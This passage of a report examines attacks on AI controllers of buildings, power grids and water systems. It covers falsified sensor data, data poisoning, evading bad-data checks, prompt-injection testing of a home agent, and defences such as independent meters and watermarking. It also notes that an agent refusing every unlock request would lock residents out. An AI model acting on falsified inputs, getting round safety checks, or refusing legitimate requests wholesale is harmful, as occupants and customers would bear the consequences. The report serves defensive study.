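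False occupancy readings can do more damage because controllers save so much energy by relying on them. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), thermostats that respond to occupancy and adjust their comfort targets can cut energy use by 30–50%. If an attacker made an empty building look full and cancelled the whole saving, energy use would rise by 43–100%. This is an upper limit because some of the saving comes from the adjusted comfort targets.

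Making a full room look emptier than it is harms the people inside. Suppose a ventilation system supplies 10 litres of fresh air a second for each person, and each person breathes out 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. With 40 people and 400 litres of fresh air a second, the carbon dioxide settles at 500 parts per million above the outdoor level. If false readings show only ten people, the system supplies 100 litres a second and the excess rises to 2,000 parts per million. A carbon dioxide sensor would reveal the problem unless the attacker had falsified its readings too.

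An experiment with a working cooling system shows how a controller can go wrong in this way without an attacker. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller whose model was trained on data from a period when real occupants were heating the space. When the pattern of heat inside changed, the model began to overestimate the temperature, so the system kept cooling before the room had reached its upper limit and wasted energy. After the researchers retrained the model on newer data, the temperature stayed close to the limit and the unnecessary cooling fell. The controller also failed to cool as expected when the room became too warm on an unusually warm day in March, because it had learned from only about a month of winter data. An attacker could try to cause either failure, but the experiment doesn't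 show how large an error deliberately falsified data could cause.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating control system with a defence against bad readings. Every five minutes, the system forecasts the temperature of each space, chooses a setting for each valve and estimates whether its previous actions helped. The forecaster, which the researchers tested on 18 months of data, has a mathematical limit on how much any single corrupt reading can influence it. This limit protects against a brief fault or one forged message, but gives less assurance against an attacker who controls a sensor for days and can send 288 slightly false readings every 24 hours. The controller also learns from the building's data every night, so a long attack could become data poisoning, although built-in limits on the controller's actions would still apply.

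The evidence for detectors of attacks on heating and cooling is weaker. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection* (2025) trains one on data from a commercial rooftop unit, including cases where a temperature sensor reads too high or too low. All the "attacks" are ordinary equipment faults, such as dirty coils and stuck dampers, that the researchers relabelled. A detector that finds these faults would help a maintenance team, but it might miss an attacker who shifts the temperature by half a degree a day or reports a plausible number of people in an empty room.

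### Evidence needed for locks, lifts and fire systems

A low attack success rate in a small test doesn't justify connecting an agent to equipment that can trap or injure people. The vision model in PromptShield Home took no wrong actions in 14 scenes. Even if those scenes were a random sample of what happens in homes, its true error rate could be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random, and one successful wording could work in every building with the same agent.

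A more convincing test would assume that the attack on the model has succeeded. Testers would choose every command the agent sends, in any order and at any time of day, and try to create a dangerous situation, which the equipment would have to prevent without the agent's help. A lift could accept floor requests while its own safety controller decided when the doors open and the car moves. A fire system could let the agent read alarms but never silence or delay them. People inside must always be able to open the locks by hand to get out, and unlocking from outside should require proof of identity that the agent can't supply. Keeping these systems on separate networks would help only if the agent had no account that worked across them.

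Tests would also have to account for people who never speak to the agent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that safety tests for agents, including one with smart locks, mostly measure harm to the user who gives the instructions. In an apartment building, the person stuck in the lift may be a neighbour or a visitor. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) offers one way to look for such cases before anyone is at risk: a language model plays the occupants of a simulated home, and the test checks whether written safety rules are followed, such as keeping the temperature within a set range whenever someone is there. Simulated occupants can reveal dangerous combinations of devices, but they may not behave like real people in a fire, so evacuation drills with the agent connected would still be necessary.

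The same tests should count genuine requests and emergencies that the agent ignores. An agent that refuses every command to unlock a door would pass a security test but lock residents out. For locks, testers should also recruit residents who don't know an attack is coming and record how many approve a request that a stranger planted.

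## Can a safety check use data the attacker does not control?

A safety check can only protect people from a deceived AI if the check's own data is accurate. A digital twin usually starts from the same measurements as the AI whose commands it checks, so false readings can cause errors in both.

Suppose the voltage on a feeder must not exceed 1.050 times its nominal value, and an AI system submits a request to release solar power that would raise it by 0.010. The true voltage is 1.044, so it would reach 1.054 and the check should reject the request. But if false readings show a voltage of 1.036, the check predicts 1.046 and approves. The arithmetic is correct but the readings are wrong, so a second check that used them would make the same mistake. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure.

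### Failures with a common cause

Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components meant to back each other up. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. In one example, two pressure sensors share one connection to the equipment they monitor. If solids plug the connection, neither sensor detects high pressure. In the voltage example, the root cause is the false data and the coupling factor is the shared estimate.

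Engineers often describe the risk with *β*, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two sensors is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time. If *β* is 0.15, both are down about 0.16% of the time, or 16 times as often.

That value comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a *β* of 15% for sensors that measure level, pressure, temperature or flow, compared with 6% in an earlier handbook. The failures it reviewed were accidental, but an attacker who controls a data channel can falsify everything on it at once, so *β* for that channel is effectively 1.

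### Checking against customers' meters

In November 2026, Xia tested whether independent meters would help, using two models of a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. One represented the real grid and determined whether each action was actually safe, and the other was the operator's twin, built from records and measurements. The test used 1,654 requests to release solar power, and every safe request would have left the voltage within 1% of the limit.

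The simulated attacker controlled the data that solar installations send through their vendors' cloud services and knew the operator's model and readings, but could not alter the substation's instruments or customers' meters. Solar data are a realistic target, since a 2025 report that Xia cites disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in inverters and cloud platforms from three major vendors. The feeder had few spare readings to check the false data against, so the attack typically raised the bad-data test total by 0.9. A rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

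A twin check with bad-data detection would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without the attack, but it approved 95% of them under attack. Reading the solar installations' voltages a second time made almost no difference, because the attacker could send the same false values again. Even the 1% safety margin, which blocked every safe request, let through 22% of the unsafe ones.

Xia's alternative reads four customer meters near the solar panels and repeats the calculation at each:

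meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.050

It then releases a quarter or half of the requested power as a trial and compares the actual rise with the prediction. This version approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, none of which would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The results also depended on the choice of meters, which the check picks from the places where the twin predicts the largest rise. When the meter check without the trial release instead picked the places with the highest estimated voltage, which an attacker can falsify, it approved 15% of unsafe requests.

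However, the new check rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no attack, compared with 3% for the ordinary one. Most of the new check's wrong rejections come from meter error. US standards require customer meters to be accurate to within 0.2% or 0.5%, according to *A Novel Approach for Phase Identification in Smart Grids* (2015). If a release would bring the voltage to 1.048, a meter that reads 0.3% too high would show 1.051. The meter check alone rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. A utility could therefore use the check only for requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit.

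Increasing the number of meters from one to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests the check approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it rejected from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters reduced both kinds of error. Lowering the fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the meter check's unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4% and its wrongful rejections from 36% to 9%.

### Why merging the meters into the estimate helps less

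A utility might prefer to add the four meters to its state estimate and let the existing check use the result. Xia compared the two methods after tuning both to reject about the same share of safe requests. The merged version approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the direct check approved 8%. (The 8% is higher than 3.1% because this comparison used a more lenient setting.)

State estimation finds the values that best fit all the readings together. The four meters outside the attacker's control typically removed only 16% of the attacker's error, because the estimate also included many false solar readings with similar nominal accuracy. In the example above, the estimate would move from 1.036 to about 1.037. Adding the predicted rise gives 1.047, so the check still approves. A direct comparison adds the same rise to the meter's reading of 1.044, which gives 1.054, so it rejects.

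Giving the solar data much less weight in the estimate reduced unsafe approvals to about 10%, but the utility has to know in advance which data to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the installations making the request, this reweighted estimate did better than the direct check because it used more untampered readings. Attacks adapted to each method got 20% of unsafe requests past the direct check and 78% past the merged estimate. A utility can still use the meters to improve its estimate, as long as the safety check also compares each reading with the limit.

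### Wrong records

Independent meters help less when the operator's records are wrong. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each check approved in Xia's tests.

| What was wrong | Twin check with bad-data detection | Customer meters and trial release |
|---|---|---|
| False data from all solar installations | 95% | 3% |
| False data from the requesting group only | 39% | 3% |
| Solar panels recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
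| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control recorded as on, but off | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator setting reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |

Wrong phase records are the most dangerous of these errors because they affect both the twin's predictions and how the check interprets the meters. If the records put solar panels on phase A when they are on phase B, the twin predicts the rise on the wrong phase. The check also uses the records to identify which phase each customer meter is on, so it may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate reading. The trial release can reveal the mistake, but close to the limit only a quarter of the power could safely be released, and the unexpected change was often too small to distinguish from meter noise.

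A utility's records of which phase each meter is on can be wrong even without an attack. Crews switch phases during repairs and maintenance, and utilities don't always track the changes, according to *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016). Software can find many of the errors by looking for meters whose readings rise and fall together. *Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation of Phase Connections in Power Distribution Systems* (2019) tested such a method on a model 123-bus feeder with meters accurate to 0.2%. The method identified 64% of phases correctly from 30 days of hourly readings and all of them from 90 days. On a real feeder with 450 meters, the method in *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022) flagged 38 phase labels, and checks on site confirmed 37 of the corrections.

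Correcting the records this way makes the phase labels depend on the same customer meters as the safety readings, so an attacker who controlled the meters could corrupt both. Site visits are slower but avoid this problem, so a utility could concentrate them on feeders where an AI controls a lot of solar power.

### Changing the grid to expose false readings

Falsified readings pass the bad-data test only if they fit the grid's current physics, so an operator can also create evidence by making a small change to the grid that the attacker doesn't know about. This is called moving-target defence.

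In the earlier example, two identical lines each carry 10 megawatts (MW). If the operator raises the reactance of one line by half, power shifts to the other, and the meters read 8 and 12 MW on the lines and 20 MW in total. An attacker who thinks the lines are still identical adds 5, 5 and 10 MW to these readings, giving 13, 17 and 30. But the altered lines would split 30 MW into 12 and 18. With the same meter accuracy as before, the test total is 7.9, which is above the alarm threshold of 5.99. If the attacker adds only 2, 2 and 4 MW, the test total is 1.3 and no alarm sounds.

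*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) found that randomly chosen changes to a grid's settings can't guarantee detection and that effective ones make the grid more expensive to run. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing the changes in a simulated 118-bus transmission grid. Six of them exposed 88–99% of attacks based on the old settings. The average extra generation cost ranged from $1,700 to $15,700 an hour across the seven, and even the lowest figure would add up to about $15 million over a year of continuous use.

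Attackers can also learn the new settings. Xiao and Weng let an attacker train on measurements taken after the changes, and detection fell as the attacker collected more of them. It fell fastest when the operator made nearly the same change whenever conditions were similar. The decline was slower when the operator chose at random from several good options. According to *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026), a change must alter what the data reveal about the network's loops to defeat an attacker who learns from data. Protecting or withholding some line measurements makes those loops harder to reconstruct.

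This defence is poorly suited to city feeders. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that exposing every possible attack requires at least twice as many lines as unknowns in the grid's state. A feeder that branches like a tree has only about one line per unknown. In microgrids, changing the reactance also has less effect because resistance makes up more of each line's impedance. The survey describes an alternative: solar inverters add small voltage signals that uncompromised sensors should register. If the attacker already controls the inverters' cloud service, as in Xia's test, the utility would have to generate those signals somewhere the service can't read them.

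### Secret signals in control commands

*An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) explains how a generator adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its normal command and keeps the exact values secret. Unaltered measurements should then contain a trace of the signal.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) illustrates the method with a simple system,

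*y*[*t* + 1] = *a* *y*[*t*] + *b*(*u*[*t*] + *e*[*t*]) + *w*[*t*]

where *y* is the measurement, *u* the normal command, *e* the secret signal and *w* random noise. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the equipment responds. After subtracting the effects of the previous measurement and the normal command, the detector should be left with *be* + *w*.

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the secret signal switches randomly between +0.2 and −0.2. The detector multiplies each value of the signal by what is left over. If the readings are genuine, these products average 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If an attacker replays last night's readings, the average is close to zero, because those readings contain last night's signal rather than the current one.

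In a simulated microgrid, the watermark signal in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Renewable-rich Microgrids Using Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) barely changed the control commands. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but can make control worse, according to *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019). On a small industrial testbed, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017) found that a watermark with changing statistical properties detected attacks better than a fixed one. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compared four detectors with similar theoretical performance and found that, on a real system, only watermarking caught a certain class of attack.

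*Simple Cracking of (Noise-Based) Dynamic Watermarking in Smart Grids* (Yildirim, Kenarangui and colleagues, 2024) rejects dynamic watermarking for grids. It describes how an attacker can evade the detector without knowing the secret signal. It argues that watermarking provides no security unless the communication links are authenticated, and that it is redundant if the links and sensors are secure and tamper-resistant. A city should therefore secure its links where it can. On old devices that can't sign messages, a watermark may still catch simple replays, but it isn't strong enough to be the only evidence for a safety decision.

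### Independence at junctions and in buildings

A city can also compare different kinds of sensors. Rausand suggests looking for coupling factors by listing what components have in common, such as design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, surroundings and location. The table does this for some possible checks.

| AI's data | Possible check | What they may share |
|---|---|---|
| Camera count | Second camera of the same model | Software flaws, passwords, fog |
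| Camera count | Loop detector read through the same roadside computer | The computer and its maintenance login |
| Vehicles' radio reports | Loop detector wired to the signal controller | The cabinet and its power supply |
| Room temperature | Second thermometer on the same wall | Anything that warms that wall |
| Number of people in a room | Carbon dioxide sensor on the same building controller | The controller and its network |
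| Number of people in a room | Carbon dioxide alarm with its own display | The room's power supply |

Shen and colleagues' detector checks vehicles' radio reports against independent evidence from roadside cameras and lidar. In simulation, it tolerated three times the normal sensor error. When it ran live, it waited a few seconds for more footage to work out where cars without radios had been. In the worst case, this raised the false alarm rate by five percentage points, while the detector still caught 98.1% of attacks. The delay hardly matters because this type of attack takes about 18 minutes to cause a traffic jam. The cameras are independent only if the attacker can't also change their video.

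In buildings, the utility's electricity meter can provide a slower check. A false temperature reading that made the cooling system remove 15% more heat would also raise electricity use, and the meter doesn't depend on the building's network. The increase wouldn't reveal the cause, because a hot day also raises electricity use. Where lives depend on a limit, it is better to use a device that responds directly to the physical quantity, such as a boiler's relief valve, because false readings can't affect it.

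### Evidence still missing from the field

Xia's results come from one simulated feeder, studied as a series of snapshots. The simulated customer meters returned readings instantly, but real ones can take minutes. Passing clouds can change the voltage in that time, so a check could approve an action based on outdated readings. The simulation also gave each meter its own random error. Real meters of the same model might all drift in the same direction on a hot day, so four readings would provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

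In *ROAM* (2026), Haider, Mali and colleagues tested a different defence, which repeatedly shuffles the identity labels of grid sensors so that an attacker can't tell which reading belongs to which sensor. On hardware that simulates a 118-bus grid in real time, each shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average. This shows that the method is fast enough, but the grid was still simulated, and the faster of the method's two ways of restoring the labels depends on keeping a secret from the attacker.

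Before relying on customer meters, a utility would need to know how long they take to respond on its own feeders, how many of its phase records are wrong and how many solar requests come within 1% of the voltage limit. If few do, rejecting 22% of those would block few requests overall. The utility would also need to know how often customer meters and solar data are wrong at the same time. Hauge and colleagues needed thousands of maintenance notifications to estimate the equivalent figure for oil and gas equipment, and a utility could start by keeping similar records.

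## How much disruption reaches the public, and can staff take over?

In April 2025, hacktivists used a weak password to open a valve at the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway, releasing an extra 497 litres of water a second for four hours. The river below can carry 20,000 litres a second, so the public was never at risk, as Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) report in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*. Similarly, an attacker who deceives an AI model may cause a large error but little harm if another part of the system absorbs the error.

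### Why some errors never reach the public

Many services have a buffer, such as the water in a tower or the heat in a building. The service keeps running through a fault if

time to notice + time to respond < buffer ÷ rate of loss

Suppose a water tower holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town uses 250 an hour. If an AI system wrongly switches off the pump, the water lasts eight hours. Staff who notice within an hour and need two more to restart the pump will prevent any shortage. If an attacker has also disabled the low-level alarm, staff may not find out until residents lose water and call.

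A heated building also gives staff hours to react. Traffic has almost no buffer, so the false reports at the Cologne junction delayed drivers immediately. An electricity grid stores so little energy that it leaves only seconds to react, which is too little time for a person. It therefore depends on reserves (generators and batteries that can quickly change their output) and on protective relays. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency where it is installed and disconnects equipment when the reading passes a set limit, whatever an AI system has commanded. This prevents damage but can also cut off customers, so some of the disruption the public experiences comes from protections that worked correctly.

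### False prices and false load forecasts

In Kortmann and Cramer's simulations, a model predicted the next day's German electricity prices from demand, wind and solar figures, and a scheduling program then chose the cheapest hours for factory production. The attacker altered those figures, but factories kept about 90% of their savings when the attacks were hard to notice.

Kortmann and Cramer tried two attacks. One made the price forecast as wrong as possible, and the other tried to make expensive hours look cheap. The first caused errors two to three times larger but cost the factories less.

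For example, suppose a factory can do some extra work in either of two hours, and electricity costs €40 per megawatt-hour in the first and €90 in the second. A false forecast of €90 and €140 is off by €50 in both hours, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour and loses nothing. A false forecast of €70 and €60 is off by only €30 in each hour, but it leads the factory to pick the second hour and pay €50 more per megawatt-hour.

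The table shows what the second attack cost four simulated plants in November 2024.

| Plant | Savings without an attack | Lost to a hard-to-notice attack | Lost to an attack five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Under the larger attack, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at a constant rate and ignore prices. All four plants still met their production targets, because the scheduling program enforces them regardless of the forecast. A separate simulated plant kept almost none of its savings under the larger attack in winter, but it kept some in summer because strong solar output made the cheap hours hard to disguise.

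The attacker knew the forecasting model, which made the test harsher than most real attacks would be. However, Kortmann and Cramer judged for themselves, from graphs, which changes were hard to notice, and didn't test this on plant operators. They also studied each plant separately. If one false forecast led many plants to shift their electricity use to the same hour, the extra demand could affect the grid and therefore other customers.

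*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* found much worse effects from much smaller errors. The researchers simulated a blackout on a feeder with 123 connection points. In the simulation, crews split the feeder into four microgrids, small grids that can run on their own, and restarted each in stages. The attacker changed a few of the weather values used to forecast demand at seven connection points. The researchers then checked whether a restart plan based on those forecasts would work with the true demand.

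| Microgrid | Fewest changed weather values that caused failure | Stage that failed | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The fourth microgrid could absorb a forecast error in the first stage of its restart but not in the second. In the first stage, true demand was 21 kilowatts (kW) above the forecast, and the inverters that keep the microgrid's voltage and frequency steady supplied the difference. In the second stage, an error of 22 kW stopped the restart, although it was only 0.8% of the 2,844 kW being supplied. By then the plan limited how quickly those inverters could change their output, to prevent a dangerous drop in frequency.

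Ordinary load forecasts are often wrong by more than 0.8%, so a plan this fragile could fail without an attack. The study assumed the forecasts were otherwise accurate, so it can't show how many of the failures would have happened anyway. The researchers suggest giving the other inverters more of the work in the early stages, so that the balancing ones have capacity left later. The 81% figure also doesn't show how long people would wait for power, because the simulation ends when a stage fails, whereas real crews would revise the plan and try again.

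The factories could tolerate large errors because they had stored products and could choose when to operate. A restarting microgrid has little spare capacity, so a utility should be most careful with AI forecasts after a blackout, when staff are also under the most pressure.

### Could hijacked appliances black out a grid?

An attacker could also change electricity demand. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor used simulations of grid models to argue that someone who hijacked enough internet-connected air conditioners and heaters could switch them all at once and cause local outages or, in the worst case, a large blackout. The attack doesn't require AI, but an AI service that controls thermostats in many homes would give an intruder a convenient way to carry it out.

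The effect depends on the size of the grid. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls at an initial rate of

*f*₀ × *ΔP* ÷ (2*HS*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *ΔP* the extra demand and *S* the combined rating of the running generators. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that full rating.

If an attacker switches on 100,000 air conditioners that use 1.5 kW each, demand rises by 150 megawatts (MW). On a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant *H* of 4 seconds and 50,000 MW of generators, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.02 hertz a second. At that rate, it would take almost a minute to fall by 1 hertz, and reserves respond within seconds. On an island with the same *H* but 1,000 MW of generators, the frequency starts to fall by 0.94 hertz a second. If relays there start disconnecting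 customers at 49 hertz, they will act after about a second.

Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with a simulation that modelled such protections in detail, on a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts and force relays to cut power to some customers. But the protections withstood a wide variety of attacks and could prevent a complete blackout.

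In 2022, Tohid Shekari, Cardenas and Raheem Beyah showed in simulation that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can do more damage by choosing when and where to switch appliances than by switching them at random. The 2019 result therefore applies best to an attacker who has many devices and little information. A utility can make the attack harder by protecting live grid data, and appliance makers can add a random delay of a few minutes to remote commands so that devices don't all switch at once. The delay has to be in the appliance, because an intruder could remove one set in the cloud service.

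### The record of physical attacks

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They included only deliberate, publicly known attacks that disrupted industry, transport, buildings or infrastructure. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells hardware for separating networks, and the other two work for a trade publication that tracks such incidents.

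The security analyst Dale Peterson considers the figures small and little changed since 2022. In *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) notes that 23 of the 57 cases involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Attacks by hacktivists rose from one to 11. One of those was the tampering with Silicon Valley's crosswalk buttons, so not every incident on the list necessarily caused serious harm.

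The list also leaves out near misses. In December 2025, attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They wiped control devices, but power and heat kept flowing. The Polish authorities concluded that losing all of the wind and solar sites at once would not have affected the national grid. Recovery from such an attack can still be slow because some old control devices are no longer sold.

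In July 2026, cyberattacks caused more than 30 water systems in Minnesota to lose control of equipment within two days, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Officials said water levels fell dramatically before backup systems started, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California city declares a ‘state of emergency’ after cyberattack on computer systems*. Even so, officials did not ask residents to change their water-drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Michigan found attacks on nine water systems, all of which were operating safely, Scripps News reported in *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

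In Clayton County, Georgia, a disrupted pumping station reduced the water pressure so much that officials told residents to boil their water, since low pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. This account comes from Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, a Vietnamese article about a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. The study counted more than 100 affected facilities, fewer than the hundreds in some other accounts. The attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out, so crews ran the equipment by hand.

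An earlier series of attacks shows how an intruder can use up a buffer unnoticed. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes intruders who altered the programs in industrial controllers and falsified the data on operators' screens. Their changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe limits.

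### Has anyone caused damage by deceiving an AI model?

None of these incidents is known to have worked by deceiving an AI model. The attackers in the water incidents changed controllers directly, and the attacker in the Monterrey intrusion used AI as a tool. In the closest case on Ginter and colleagues' list, a container ship ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 because its navigation system received false GPS signals. Like a deceived AI model, the system worked as designed on a false input, but nothing in the account suggests that it used AI.

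The public record is too thin to rule out attacks that deceive AI models. In 65% of the 2025 cases, public reports didn't explain how the attack had disrupted operations, and only about 20 cases were explained. Even if those 20 were a random sample, finding no deceived models among them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to 14%. The real share is probably far lower, because Ginter and colleagues have good reason to think most of the unexplained cases were ransomware.

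Operators often don't know what happened. Fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, according to Dragos figures in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Dragos found that 30% of its 2025 investigations began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Other operators may know more than they publish. After an apparent attack on an Illinois dam in November 2026, officials gave no details of the attack, though they said staff had kept the dam running, according to CBS News' *Illinois officials investigating "apparent cyberattack" on Monday at Algonquin Dam*.

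Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden, because people notice power outages. This is a good argument that outages are noticed, but a weaker one that their causes are. A utility that bought too little power because of a false forecast would probably blame the weather or the model. If it then bought the missing power at a higher price, there would be no physical effect and the case wouldn't qualify for the list.

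Past attacks are also an imperfect guide to future ones. According to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Dragos reports that several groups now study how control loops work after breaking into a network. An attacker who understands the loop would know which false reading or forecast does the most damage.

### Running the service by hand

Manual operation helped during the 2026 water attacks. It had also worked in November 2023 near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where attackers hacked a controller that still had its factory password. Operators took the controller offline and ran the pumping station by hand, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*.

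It is less certain how long staff can keep running systems manually. In a SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's summary of the OT Cyber Coalition's report. Some of the other 85% may be able to run a reduced service for weeks, and the respondents were not specifically from city services.

The SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) suggests that 48 hours would often be too short. Organisations contained 60% of incidents within that time, but almost 20% took more than a month to fix completely. Some services resume before repairs are finished, so manual work wouldn't always have to last as long as the repairs. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% had a written plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it, but having enough staff to follow such a plan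 for long seems harder than having the plan.

Suppose a water utility normally runs 12 pumping stations from one control room. Keeping one person at each station around the clock would take 36 people a day on eight-hour shifts, or 24 on 12-hour shifts. A utility with 20 operators would have to leave some stations unattended. Remote control is attractive partly because it needs fewer staff, so adopting it can lead a utility to cut the people it would need to run the stations manually.

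Automation can also remove the manual procedure that staff would fall back on. When an attack in June 2025 disabled Russia's electronic system for certifying animal products, some food processors switched to paper certificates. Ginter and colleagues report that others had automated their plants so fully that they could no longer accept paper, and that some perishable food went to waste.

People are too slow for some tasks, such as adjusting a feeder's voltage each time a cloud passes. The fallback for these tasks should be a simple automatic controller that staff supervise. Manual operation suits slower equipment such as pumps and boilers, provided that crews can read gauges on the equipment itself instead of trusting a screen that an intruder may have falsified.

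Staff must also recognise when the AI is wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, yet they must still take over when conditions are unusual. In a 1999 study using a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

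These results come from a flight simulator, and trained grid operators may be more sceptical. But the results fit the recent finding that few users notice when a compromised AI agent deceives them. They also weaken the case for relying on human approval as the last defence, especially with AI that is almost always right. A utility could have operators make their own forecast before they see the AI's, at least on some days, and schedule regular shifts without the AI to keep them in practice.

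### Data and exercises that would measure the risk

Researchers could estimate the harm to the public with

attacks per system per year × share that get past the protections × customer-hours lost each time

If there are two attacks a year for every 1,000 AI systems, one in ten gets past the protections, and each successful attack causes 50,000 customer-hours of disruption, the expected disruption is 10 customer-hours per system per year. These numbers are invented because nobody has the data to produce real ones.

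To calculate the first number, utilities would have to report how many AI systems they run and every attack on them. Reports to regulators are mostly confidential, but a shared database could publish them with the names removed. Each operator should save the model's inputs, output and version, the command that followed, and readings from independent sensors. Investigators could then tell whether an error came from manipulated inputs or a fault in the model. The second number also requires records of near misses, such as a false forecast whose error reserve power made up for. Current lists leave these out.

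Exercises could help show whether staff can take over. The SANS Institute recommends that engineers lead a discussion exercise every quarter. This tests whether people know what to decide, but not whether they can run 12 pumping stations on the third night without AI or remote control. To test that, a utility could switch off both in one district for 72 hours when demand is low, keeping them ready to switch back on. It would record staff hours, mistakes and any loss of service.

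Overreliance needs a separate test in a control-room simulator. Some crews would work normal shifts with an AI forecast that is usually right but that testers occasionally falsify without warning. Other crews would face the same conditions without the AI. Comparing the two groups would show how large an error operators accept and how long they take to notice it. A utility could then compare that delay with the time its buffers provide.

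For restoration after a blackout, researchers should first repeat the simulation with ordinary forecast errors and no attacker. If the restart plans fail nearly as often, utilities need more reserve even if no one attacks the forecast. For hijacked appliances, a laboratory could connect real relays to a simulated grid and let testers choose when and where to switch the appliances, as the 2022 attacker did. The main result should be how many customers lose power and for how long, including those the relays disconnect by design.
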